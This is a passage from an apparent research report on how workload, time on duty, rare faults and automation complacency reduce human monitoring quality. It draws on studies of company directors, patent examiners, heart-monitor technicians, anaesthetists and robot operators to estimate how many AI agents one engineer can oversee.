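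Directors do not take time equally from all their companies. Masulis and Mobbs (2013), in *Independent director incentives*, ranked each director's seats by the company's market value, since a seat at a larger company brings more prestige and better chances of further appointments. Directors attended less than 75% of meetings in 2.13% of cases at their most prestigious company and 3.08% at their least prestigious. Vernon Loucks, for example, attended at least 75% of meetings every year at Anheuser-Busch, his largest company, but fell short in two years at Affymetrix, a smaller one.

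Large companies might have better attendance for other reasons, such as greater public scrutiny. To check this, Masulis and Mobbs looked at 319 cases in which a director's seat at one company had become relatively more prestigious because another of the director's companies had shrunk. The directors then missed fewer meetings at the first company, relative to other independent directors on the same board. The effect was stronger in the 81 cases where the first company had not grown. The attention a director gives one company therefore seems to depend partly on the director's other companies.

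An emergency at a large company is therefore likely to harm the director's smaller companies, while trouble at a small company may hardly affect the larger ones. Consistent with this, Masulis and Zhang estimated weaker effects when they added distractions from directors' less prestigious board seats.

Smaller companies also risk losing the director altogether when they get into difficulty. Masulis and Mobbs found that directors were quick to give up their lower-ranked seats when those companies did badly. Distraction seems to make directors more likely to leave. In Masulis and Zhang's data, a large fall in a company's share performance raised the probability of a director leaving unexpectedly by 0.5 percentage points for directors who were not distracted and by 1.4 points for those who were.

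An engineer might set priorities in a similar way. If managers ask about the claims software every morning and nobody asks about the finance reports, the engineer will probably take time from the reports to fix a fault in the claims software, even if an error in the reports would do more damage.

### When the harm is greatest

Longer distractions do more harm. The effects were larger in the roughly 17% of Masulis and Zhang's observations where the director was distracted for the entire financial year, and in the 11% where there were at least two distractions that each lasted for most of the year. We can't tell from these results whether a second emergency does more damage than the first, and knowing that would help in deciding how many agents one person can safely oversee.

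Short distractions seem to do little lasting damage. Masulis and Zhang found that the effects occurred mainly in the year of the distraction. Falato and colleagues found longer-lasting losses, possibly because a death often left a committee with extra work for a long time.

The effect also depends on which director is distracted. Directors who joined the board before the current chief executive took office are probably more independent, because they do not owe their appointment to that person. In Masulis and Zhang's data, a typical increase in the share of these directors who were distracted lowered return on assets by 0.7 percentage points. The drop was 0.3 points for directors appointed later, and statistically unclear. Distraction had no clear effect among outside directors who were not independent because they had business ties to the company.

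When a director is distracted, the work that director is responsible for tends to suffer most. Masulis and Zhang found that the accounts suffered mainly when members of the audit committee were distracted, and that acquisitions suffered mainly when directors with acquisition experience were distracted. Stein and Zhao found that chief executives' pay rose more when the distracted director sat on the compensation committee. Distraction is therefore most dangerous when nobody else on the board can do the same job.

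Colleagues can sometimes make up for a distracted director, and in the *Busy Directors* model the harm depends partly on how they respond. If they help, small boards should suffer more, because they have fewer people to step in. Stein and Zhao found that small boards did suffer more, and so did Falato and colleagues, according to a digest of their study by Sanders (2015), also called *Distracted Directors*. Wang and Verwijmeren likewise found that one distracted director did less harm on boards with more outside directors. But Masulis and Zhang found clearer effects on boards with at least eleven members than on those with seven or fewer. They suggest that large boards work less efficiently and depend more on their independent directors.

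Studies also disagree about whether distraction does more harm when directors already have a heavy load. Falato and colleagues found larger losses when the distracted directors held more seats, while Masulis and Zhang found more harm when they held fewer than three. Perhaps busy directors had been giving each company so little attention that losing some of it mattered less. If so, an emergency could do more harm in a small fleet of agents that an engineer watches closely than in a large one that the engineer was hardly watching.

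### Other possible explanations

Attendance is a crude measure of monitoring. US companies don't normally publish each director's attendance, and only have to report which directors missed more than a quarter of the year's meetings. Wang and Verwijmeren point out that a fall from 100% to 80%, or from 70% to 20%, therefore doesn't show up in the data. They think this leads them to underestimate the effect on attendance. Attendance, like committee membership, also doesn't prove that a director works carefully. The attendance figures help confirm that the events distract directors, but the evidence of harm comes from the companies' results.

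The studies of deaths have a different problem, which is that a death also leaves company A's board one member short. Wang and Verwijmeren note that it creates uncertainty about the replacement too. If company A found someone at once, the surviving directors would have little extra work. Falato and colleagues checked how quickly companies replaced the dead director and concluded that the effect on committees was long-lasting. Their comparison also accounts for most other consequences of a smaller board, because the hotel chain's director and the food company's director both sit on the depleted board. It doesn't account for anything that particularly affects committee colleagues, who may, for example, have known the dead director better and lost a more useful contact.

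Masulis and Zhang tested a similar idea by looking at directors whose committee colleagues had fallen ill or left without being replaced, and found only weak effects. This gives some reason to doubt the size of the effect that Falato and colleagues found. However, Masulis and Zhang considered only nominating and compensation committees, whereas the losses after a death were largest for audit committees. Masulis and Zhang's main results don't depend on this question, because most of the distractions they studied left the boards unchanged.

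Two studies suggest that the harm comes from distraction and not just from directors who are bad at their jobs. A weak director might let one company get into trouble and also neglect another, even without being distracted. Stein and Zhao tested this by moving each executive's bad years at random to years when the employer had not been in trouble. If a lack of ability explained the results, the timing would not matter and the false bad years would appear as harmful as the real ones. Over 1,000 repetitions, the effects disappeared on average. Masulis and Zhang also got consistent results when they left out every event that might reflect badly on the director, such as poor performance and misconduct investigations.

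The most serious worry, raised earlier about natural experiments, is that a recession or another shared shock might have hurt both companies. Masulis and Zhang compared companies with others in the same industry and year, left out events at major customers and suppliers, and repeated the analysis without recession years. The results held. Illnesses and awards, which have nothing to do with the economy, had effects of about the same size on profit and company value, but there were too few of them to estimate these effects precisely.

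Wang and Verwijmeren also found that companies lost value when their directors were distracted by an industry that was doing well. The effect was smaller than for industries in trouble, perhaps because bad news puts more pressure on directors. This result fits with directors being busy elsewhere and is difficult to explain by a shared shock. If the software company in the earlier example had suffered because its business was linked to the car industry, good news for carmakers should have helped it.

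## Do busy directors help or harm a company that is itself in crisis?

Busy directors may help a company in crisis, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that their other companies suffer. Two studies found that companies with busy boards did better in a crisis than others. Both measured the boards' performance by company value, which doesn't show whether busy directors monitored more closely, gave better advice or were simply more capable. A safer conclusion is that a heavy load does less harm than usual in a crisis, perhaps because directors give the troubled company more of their time.

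### Busy boards in the Great Recession

*Are Busy Directors Harmful or Helpful?* (2018) tested whether the relation between busy directors and company value changed during the recession of 2007 to 2009. It compared each company with itself in other years, using about 14,000 yearly observations.

Outside the crisis, companies with busier directors were worth less, as in most of the studies described earlier. But during the crisis, a one-standard-deviation increase in busyness raised Tobin's q by 6.41%.

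But busy directors may only have stopped reducing value in the recession, rather than adding to it. In one of the study's supplementary estimates, when a board goes from having no busy directors to being half busy, Tobin's q falls by 0.17 in a normal year but rises by about 0.1 in the recession. Another estimate also allows for general conditions in each year and for larger boards doing better in the recession. In that estimate, q falls by 0.35 in a normal year and still falls in the recession, but only by 0.03.

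Comparing each company with itself doesn't remove differences in how badly a recession hurts each one. If well-known directors tend to join companies with loyal customers, those companies will lose less value in a recession whatever their boards do. The study controlled for some of these differences, such as debt and cash reserves, but it had no natural experiment that changed how busy the directors were.

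### Fires, storms and cyberattacks

Croci, Hertig and colleagues (2020), in *The Advisory and Monitoring Roles of the Board*, studied emergencies at single companies rather than a recession, which affects almost every company at once. They searched US companies' annual reports for 355 words and phrases, such as "explosion" and "cyberattack", and checked the 17,257 results by hand. This left about 375 events between 1999 and 2016, including a fire at the food manufacturer TreeHouse Foods and a cyberattack on eBay. Nearly three quarters were natural hazards, mostly severe weather.

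The average abnormal return over the five trading days around an event was −0.86%. Companies with busier boards lost less. On a board with six independent directors, one more busy director raised the expected abnormal return by about 1.1 percentage points, more than the average loss. Companies with larger boards also did better, while those with a higher share of independent directors did worse.

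These estimates come from the 274 events for which Croci and colleagues had enough data. A third of all the events happened in 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, so the same few storms probably account for many of them. The result for busy boards held when Croci and colleagues allowed for this. It also held over eleven days, and when they accounted for the chief executive's age, experience and financial incentives.

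The published version of *Board characteristics and firm resilience* (Croci, Hertig and colleagues, 2024) found no stable relation between busy boards and long-run company performance, and its results did not hold for shocks that hit a whole industry. These limits make it hard to treat this paper as confirmation of the Great Recession study, even though both seem to favour busy directors.

A share price reaction is also only a forecast, because in the first few days after a fire investors haven't yet seen how well the board copes. The lack of a clear long-run difference may mean that they guessed wrong, or that most of these events were too small to affect a company's results for long.

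### Talent, advice or attention

Because of the selection problem, a busy board is also likely to be a talented one, and talent may matter most in a crisis. If this explains the results, the extra seats themselves do no good, and the company would do at least as well if the same directors gave up their other boards. Neither study can test this explanation, because both compare boards made up of different people. The merger studies described earlier handle the selection problem better, but they estimate the average effect of losing a seat, not the effect during a crisis.

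Busy directors might also give better advice. A board monitors managers by checking what they have done, and stopping or replacing them if necessary, and it advises them by helping them decide what to do next. These two jobs compete for directors' time. Monitoring can also make advising harder, because managers may tell a strict board less about their problems.

Croci and colleagues favour the advice explanation. They argue that busy directors and large boards are worse at monitoring but better at advising, and that the opposite is true of independent directors. Since companies with busy, large and less independent boards lost less, they conclude that advice matters more than monitoring in a crisis.

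Croci and colleagues' data offer little direct support for the idea that directors' advice helped. They used committee membership to count the independent directors who mainly monitored and those who mainly advised. Neither number made a clear difference to the share price. Experience in the company's industry, which ought to improve advice, didn't help either, and by one measure companies with more of it lost more. Croci and colleagues suggest that the useful advice was specific to the disruption, but they did not observe any advice.

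Companies that have recently gone public provide better evidence about the value of directors' advice. They have little experience of public markets, so they probably rely heavily on their directors for guidance. *Are busy boards detrimental?* (Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan, 2013) found that busy boards were common at these companies and added to their value. The benefit extended to all but the most established companies, which may need monitoring more than advice. In an early version of the research, presented by Lowry (2010), 49% of newly listed companies with venture capital backing had busy boards.

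However, these busy directors typically worked for large venture capital firms, according to a 2013 summary by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. Sitting on several boards is part of a venture capitalist's main job, and the firm often owns a stake in each company. A venture capitalist therefore has more time for board work, and a stronger incentive to do it well, than a chief executive who holds two outside seats. Venture capitalists may also be good at choosing companies that would have done well anyway. And the companies were young, not in crisis, so the evidence shows only that busy directors can be useful where advice is scarce.

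The remaining explanation is that busy directors shift their attention to a company in crisis. As the previous section described, directors attend more meetings at companies in troubled industries and fewer elsewhere. A busy director who normally gives a company too little time might therefore give it enough once it is in trouble. This would explain why a heavy load stops being harmful in a crisis, but not why a busy board would do better than one whose directors had enough time all along, unless the busy directors are also more talented or better connected.

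If the advantage of busy boards comes from attention, it should disappear when several of a director's companies are in trouble at once, because the director has no quiet company to take time from. This fits with Croci and colleagues' results, which did not hold for industry-wide shocks. It fits less well with the Great Recession, when most directors' other companies were probably struggling too. Talent or useful contacts, for example with banks, may be a better explanation for that period.

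Directors also don't always stay to help. Fich and Shivdasani found that busy directors were more likely than others to leave after poor results. Croci and colleagues point out that abandoning a troubled company can damage a director's reputation, but some evidently leave anyway.

None of this shows that busy directors monitor better in a crisis. A company's value might rise because a director knows a lender, recommends a good lawyer or reassures investors by being on the board. Neither study measured direct signs of better monitoring, such as whether busy boards became quicker to dismiss a failing chief executive or to catch errors in the accounts.

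In *Building Resilience in a Crisis Through Boards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a US survey from early 2020 to study what boards did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that a board's expertise contributed to the company's resilience through the board's involvement in crisis planning and its creative effort in finding solutions. Both sound more like advising than monitoring. But the study concerned directors' expertise and differences in how they think, not how many board seats they held, and such an early survey couldn't show how the companies fared later.

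### When work at one company helps at another

A director who spends time on one company has less time for the others, but may also learn something useful there. *Busy Directors*, by Alexander Ljungqvist and Konrad Raff, includes both effects in a mathematical model.

Suppose Maria sits on the boards of companies A and B, while Tom sits only on B's board. Something happens at A that makes Maria work harder there. She now has less time, so monitoring B becomes more costly for her. On the other hand, what she learns at A may make her better at monitoring B. The balance between these effects is

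*S* = *λ* × Δ*V* × *k* − *τ*

Here Δ*V* is how much more B is worth when its board finds out what it needs to know, and *λ* is the share of that gain that Maria takes into account. The term *k* is how much each extra unit of work at A improves her ability to monitor B, and *τ* is how much harder it is for her to work on B when she is busier at A. Maria works harder at both companies if *S* is positive and neglects B if it is negative.

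How Tom then responds to Maria depends on another number, *γ*. If *γ* is positive, he works harder when she does and less hard when she withdraws. This is likely when directors need each other's help, as in a fraud investigation, or when Tom would be embarrassed to be the only one who had not prepared. If *γ* is negative, he does more when she does less, and less when she does more. This is more likely in a search for a new chief executive, where one director's good suggestion may be enough.

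For each extra unit of effort that Maria puts into A, her effort at B changes by *S* ÷ (1 − *γ*²), and Tom's changes by *γ* times that amount. Suppose nothing she learns at A is useful at B, and *τ* is 0.3, so that *S* is −0.3. If *γ* is 0.4, Maria reduces her effort at B by 0.36 units and Tom reduces his by 0.14. If *γ* is −0.4, Maria cuts back by the same amount, but Tom adds 0.14 units. (These numbers are invented.)

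The chance that B's board learns what it needs to know depends on each director's effort multiplied by that director's ability. In the example, Tom's extra work makes up for Maria's absence only if he is at least two and a half times as able as she is. If he is more able than that, B gains when Maria becomes busier elsewhere. The table shows the outcome in each possible case when *S* is large enough to matter.

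| | Tom matches Maria (*γ* above zero) | Tom offsets Maria (*γ* below zero) |
|---|---|---|
| Work at A helps at B (*S* above zero) | Both do more, and B gains | Maria does more and Tom less. B gains unless Tom is much more able |
| Work at A gets in the way (*S* below zero) | Both do less, and B loses | Maria does less and Tom more. B loses unless Tom is much more able |

A busy director can therefore help or harm a company, depending on what the director's companies have in common and how colleagues react, and a simple limit on board seats doesn't reflect either factor.

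### A test using brokerage closures

To test the model, Ljungqvist and Raff needed events that gave directors more work at one company without directly affecting the other companies they served. Between 2000 and 2008, 43 US stockbrokers closed their research departments because the research was no longer profitable. Their analysts stopped covering 2,180 companies for reasons unrelated to those companies' prospects. Ljungqvist and Raff expected directors to monitor a company more closely once fewer outsiders were monitoring it.

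Attendance records support this. In the year after a company lost an analyst, its directors became about 0.27 percentage points more likely to attend at least 75% of their meetings. The increase was as large for directors who sat on several boards as for the rest.

Outcomes at these directors' other companies depended on how similar the companies were. Ljungqvist and Raff treated two companies as related if one's profits helped explain the other's, after allowing for market and industry trends.

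| Relation between the two companies | Change in the shared director's chance of attending at least 75% of meetings at the other company | Abnormal return of the other company, two or more directors affected | Abnormal return of the other company, five or more directors affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 0.65 percentage points higher | 0.14% | 0.74% |
| Unrelated | 0.86 percentage points lower | −0.38% | −1.17% |

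The changes in attendance look small, but only about 2.5% of the shared directors fell short of the 75% standard. The share price results are less certain. Across all 7,877 cases, the other company's share price did not clearly change. A difference appeared only when several of its directors were affected, or when the company that lost an analyst had few analysts left. Only 186 cases had five or more affected directors.

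Ljungqvist and Raff also compared companies by industry. Directors again attended less at companies in unrelated industries. In related industries the estimates were positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One reason for the uncertainty is that few directors serve two very similar companies, because US competition law prevents people from sitting on the boards of direct competitors.

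No such law applies to AI agents, and the engineer at the insurance company has twelve of them fixing faults in the same claims software. One person could find it easier to oversee the same number of agents if the agents were similar, but would also be more likely to face many failures at once.

However, losing an analyst is a mild problem that gives directors a reason to attend an extra meeting. A serious emergency might take up all their time, leaving none to apply what they learned at one company to another.

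### Whether colleagues fill the gap

Ljungqvist and Raff also found that when a shared director misses meetings, the other directors normally miss more too. If the shared director attended fewer than 75% of meetings, the others became about 13 percentage points less likely to reach 75% themselves.

The size of this effect is uncertain. A simple comparison puts it at only 1.1 points, but directors may anticipate each other's behaviour, and attendance is a poor measure of effort. Ljungqvist and Raff obtained the larger figure by using shared directors' past attendance to predict which of them would fall short. This assumes that a director's past attendance affects colleagues only through the director's current attendance. Both estimates point in the same direction.

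The pattern was different when Company B was in crisis. Company A had lost an analyst, which made the shared director busier there and left less attention for B. The result therefore shows what directors' colleagues do when they fail to turn up, not that busy directors come to the aid of a company in trouble.

Ljungqvist and Raff looked at three kinds of crisis:

- an activist hedge fund, which buys shares in order to press for changes, targeted the company
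- the share price fell by at least 25% in a year
- the company wrote off goodwill worth at least 25% of its assets, which amounts to admitting that it had paid too much for acquisitions.

When a hedge fund had targeted the company and the shared director was missing, colleagues became 3.6 percentage points *more* likely to meet the attendance standard. This result is only just statistically significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.047).

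Ljungqvist and Raff's published estimates don't really support their claim that colleagues also compensated in the other two kinds of crisis. Adding the estimates up in the same way gives a change of about −0.2 points in both cases, which is close to zero. Colleagues apparently stopped following the absent director's example, but they did not do more to make up for the absence.

Hedge fund campaigns may be different because activists often try to replace board members, which gives directors a personal reason to attend meetings. A fall in the share price hurts shareholders but may not put any particular director's seat at risk.

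Even in the hedge fund cases, we know only that colleagues attended more often. Ljungqvist and Raff did not test whether this protected the company's value. In their model, it would do so only if the colleagues were capable enough. A team that oversees AI agents therefore shouldn't assume that its members will cover for a distracted colleague just because something has gone wrong. Members may need to be clearly responsible for covering, and to know enough about the colleague's agents to be useful.

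## Do people who supervise machines, patients or case files show the same decline?

People in these jobs mostly show the same decline. Patent examiners approve more applications when they have less time for each one. People who watch heart monitors react more slowly when they have more patients, and surgical patients do slightly worse when their anaesthetist covers more operations at once. Some of this evidence is stronger than the evidence on directors, because researchers could follow the same person under different loads or assign loads at random.

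But people also miss faults for reasons that have little to do with load. They may have been watching for too long, or real faults may be so rare that they no longer expect one. Giving an overloaded engineer fewer agents to oversee helps, but it may not help an engineer who has spent three hours reading logs in which nothing was wrong.

### Less time for each case

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent by searching earlier patents and publications to check that it is new and not obvious. They spend 19 hours on an application on average, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the time allowed by about 10% to 15%.

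In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to measure what happens when the same person has less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promotion doesn't bring an examiner better applications.

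| Pay grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, simple tools | Rise in grant rate since the lowest grade | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
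| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

When examiners had roughly half as much time, their grant rate was 10 to 19 percentage points higher, a large increase given that they granted 68% of all applications in the sample.

The examiners seem to have saved time on the most laborious checks. They found fewer of the relevant earlier publications themselves and became less likely to reject an invention as obvious, which usually requires combining several sources. The extra patents seem to have been weaker. After these promotions, inventors who received a US patent were less likely to get one for the same invention in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application.

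A promotion also brings more pay, and the last two promotions in the table bring less checking by senior colleagues. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, where the amount of checking stayed the same, and they didn't keep rising with pay increases within a grade. Examiners who stayed long enough in one grade began to grant fewer patents, and by their ninth year at GS-14 their grant rate was more than 5 points lower than when they arrived. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to find better grounds for rejection, and that each promotion sets them back by leaving them less time. For the middle grades, this pattern comes from the minority of examiners who waited years for promotion, so it may not apply to those who rose quickly.

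Patent examiners who are short of time approve too many applications rather than making random mistakes, because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can give reasons to refuse it. If an agent's work goes into use unless an engineer objects, an overloaded engineer will probably approve too much as well. Someone who looked only at the approval rate might then wrongly conclude that the agents had improved.

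### More patients for each watcher

In many hospitals, technicians in a separate room watch the heart signals of patients on the wards. Their job resembles the engineer's checks on quiet agents, since most patients are fine most of the time. There is no standard number of patients per technician. A trial record on MedPath, a database of clinical trials, gives a range of 16 to 72.

In *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry*, a randomised trial, Segall and colleagues (2015) tested how the number of patients being monitored affects response time. They assigned 42 technicians and nurses to watch the heart signals of 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The signals were recordings from real patients, except for those of one simulated patient who went into ventricular fibrillation. In this condition the heart quivers instead of pumping, and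 the patient dies within minutes without treatment. Participants also had to document events and make phone calls, as they would at work.

People with more patients took longer to report the emergency and did worse on their other tasks. Those with 48 patients missed the 20-second response target significantly more often than any other group. Participants were assigned their load, which researchers could not do with company boards, so differences in ability are an unlikely explanation.

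The study by Segall and colleagues had only eight or nine people in each group, too few to locate a threshold between a safe and an unsafe number of patients. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, reports that delays in the study became significant above 40 patients. But responses slowed as loads increased, and the 48-patient group may have been the first in which the difference was large enough to be statistically significant.

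A hospital may also accept a slower response for some purposes. Medical Xpress (2016) reports on a monitoring unit where each technician watched up to 48 patients. Over the period studied, doctors ordered monitoring for 99,048 patients and the unit sent 410,534 notifications to nurses. Emergency teams attended 3,243 of the patients, and in 979 of these cases the heart's rhythm or rate had changed within the previous hour. The unit gave accurate notice of 79% of those changes, which could be useful even if the technicians would often miss a 20-second target. About one change in five went without accurate notice, but we can't tell how many of these a technician with fewer patients would have caught.

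Anaesthetists have far fewer things to oversee at once. In US hospitals, one anaesthetist often supervises several operations while a specialist nurse or trainee stays with each patient. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, studied 578,815 adults who had major surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many operations each patient's anaesthetist was covering on average, then matched patients so that the groups were similar in health, type of operation and hospital.

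| Operations covered at once, on average | Patients | Died or had a major complication within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The increase from the first row to the last amounts to one more death or major complication for every 145 patients. Most of it came at the highest load. The rate rose by 0.19 percentage points from the first group to the second, and by another 0.5 points from the second to the third. This fits the idea that harm occurs mainly when two patients need the anaesthetist at the same moment, which becomes much more likely as operations are added.

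The study did not use a natural experiment, however. Hospitals may have each anaesthetist cover more operations on days when surgeons and nurses are also short of time, and matching patients doesn't correct for that. Hospitals might also give the easiest cases to the anaesthetists who cover the most operations. If the matching did not fully account for this, the real effect of load would be larger than the table shows.

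Anaesthetists are highly trained, and each patient has another professional in the room, yet supervising four operations instead of two still seems to make a difference. An engineer with 20 agents usually has nobody else watching each one, although most mistakes by agents are much easier to reverse than mistakes in surgery.

### How many robots one person can run

Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines that one person can manage, which they call *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it going properly again. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of it is thinking and not pressing buttons. The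 formula is

fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

While one robot runs unattended, the person has time to deal with NT ÷ IT others. The robot itself accounts for the extra 1.

If an AI agent works for 58 minutes and then needs two minutes of the engineer's time, the fan-out is 58 ÷ 2 + 1, or 30. The earlier arithmetic on spare time gave the same limit.

To manage 30 agents, however, the engineer would need them to ask for help one at a time, each just as the engineer finished helping the previous one. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) examines what happens when unmanned aircraft don't need attention in such a convenient order, and identifies three kinds of delay. The operator needs time to switch to an aircraft and work out what it is doing. Aircraft have to wait when several need attention at once. An aircraft may also go without help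 because the operator has lost track of the situation and doesn't realise it needs any.

Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each agent spends one minute per hour waiting in a queue and another minute waiting for the engineer to notice it, the fan-out falls by half, to 58 ÷ 4 + 1, or about 15 agents.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including the delays lowered the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67%. The largest delays came from operators losing track of the situation. Better automation only partly solved this. When the system handled routine decisions and left only the exceptions to people, lost awareness alone still reduced capacity by 36%. In the example, these reductions would cut 30 agents to 10 or 19.

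The second formula is arguably too strict for some agents. While one agent waits in a queue, the engineer can help another, so waiting doesn't use up the engineer's time as the formula implies. The waiting time is better understood as a penalty for delay. That penalty makes sense for an aircraft that might run out of fuel, but less so for a coding agent that stops and waits for an answer, because it loses little except time. The penalty makes more sense for an agent that has gone wrong and is still running.

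### Why real numbers are lower than the formula

People usually manage fewer robots than the simple formula allows. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search task. Adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight, according to a summary of their results in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots.

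Teams in the field can be even more cautious. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a team that sent only four robots into an underground search competition so that its single supervisor could follow the data from all of them. A larger fleet might have explored faster, but the supervisor would have had less time for problems the robots could not solve themselves. In the final, one robot met fog too thick for it to plan a route. The supervisor steered it through by camera, and it then explored new areas and reported six more of the objects the team was looking for.

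The fan-out formula gives much larger numbers for some recent robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) presents a method that lets a robot arm practise a task with little human help. On the task that needed the least help, the robot ran for 2,472 seconds and required 21 seconds of a person's time. On the task that needed the most, it ran for 1,365 seconds and required 42. Ten robots would therefore take up between 8.5% and 31% of one person's time, depending on the task. The formula would allow at least 30 robots per person on any of the tasks and more than 100 on the easiest. But these are calculations from a single robot, and the paper notes that averages don't limit how many robots might need help at once.

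The formula overestimates fan-out partly because interaction time isn't constant. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person with more robots has to remember more about what each one is doing, which makes every interaction harder. If keeping track of 30 agents raised the engineer's interaction time from two minutes to three, fan-out would fall from 30 to about 20.

Neglect time is also hard to know in advance. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run unattended from how long its operator *thinks* it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. Checking too early wastes the operator's time, and checking too late leaves robots standing still or doing the wrong thing. In the paper's experiment, the two most widely used fan-out models both overestimated how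 many robots people managed.

Neglect time is particularly hard to estimate when a robot seems to be doing well. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that heads quickly towards its target but is entering a dead end and will have to come all the way back. An agent that makes steady progress on the wrong problem presents the same difficulty.

Not every way of raising fan-out is an improvement. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more useful. More detailed instructions may let it run longer but take so long to write that the person gains nothing. Sending one command to a whole group saves more time, because the person spends the interaction time only once. The engineer could do this with the twelve agents that work on the claims software, but a bad instruction would then go to all twelve.

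### When the watch goes on too long

Time on watch, as well as load, can make people miss faults. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on submarine patrols became less likely to notice the enemy as their watch went on. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance.

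The task was easy, and each person had only one dial to watch. Yet participants missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that. The decline largely disappeared when they took half-hour turns with breaks in between. Later researchers found this decline, called the *vigilance decrement*, in many other monitoring tasks.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the decline. Some think monotony makes people's minds wander. Others point out that people find such tasks tiring and stressful, which suggests that the effort uses up their mental resources. People may also become more reluctant to report a fault as they learn how rarely one occurs. In that case they can still tell a fault from normal behaviour, but they need stronger evidence before they report one.

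Food safety inspectors show a similar decline over a working day, although their job is far more varied. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied thousands of inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. Inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each additional inspection that day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. At that rate, the fourth restaurant of the day would receive about 9% fewer citations than if it had been the first. Inspectors also cited 5.1% fewer violations when an inspection might run past the end of their usual working day.

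These are probably separate effects. Tiredness may explain why inspectors become more lenient with every visit, and wanting to go home may explain why they find fewer problems at half past five. In both cases, they have no more restaurants to deal with at once than a colleague who is starting the day, so giving them fewer restaurants would help only by shortening their day.

Ibanez and Toffel also found that poor compliance at one place led inspectors to cite more violations at the next. An engineer who has just found a serious mistake in one agent's work might likewise review the next agent's more strictly, and might be too trusting after a run of good work.

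Workload and time on duty can both slow the same person. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses responded faster when they had only one patient, and a little more slowly with each hour of their shift. They were also faster if they had already answered an alarm for the same patient, possibly because they knew more about the case. In the trial by Segall and colleagues, everyone watched for four hours, so time on duty may have slowed all the participants, but it can't explain why those with 48 patients were slower than those with 16.

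### When real faults are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects, in a task resembling airport luggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The images were no harder, and people still looked at them one at a time. They had apparently learned to stop searching sooner because there was almost never a tool to find.

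As agents make fewer mistakes, their overseer will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain. The total number missed can still fall. Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 pieces of work and misses faults at the same rates as people in the experiment. If half of the work is faulty, the engineer misses 35 of the 500 faults. If 1% is faulty, the engineer misses three of the 10. The danger is that a company assumes the engineer will still catch 93% of the mistakes and gives the agents more dangerous work on that basis.

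Reducing the number of agents doesn't change this by itself. If 1% of the work is faulty, 1% of the engineer's share is faulty whether the engineer has five agents or 20. Having fewer agents leaves more time to check each piece of work, but people who don't expect to find faults may not use it. False alarms make the problem worse because they add to the times people look and find nothing.

### Relying on automation when there is other work to do

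Overseers often face several of these problems at once. They have other work to do, and the automatic system they supervise is nearly always right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied this combination with a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults, and they had to step in if it missed one.

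The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. When the same participants had only the gauges to watch, they noticed nearly every failure, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

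The problem therefore arose only when people trusted the automation and also had other tasks competing for their attention. They then paid less attention to the system that seemed to be working well, much as directors move their time from companies without apparent problems to troubled ones. This is usually sensible, but it fails when the system that seems fine has gone wrong.

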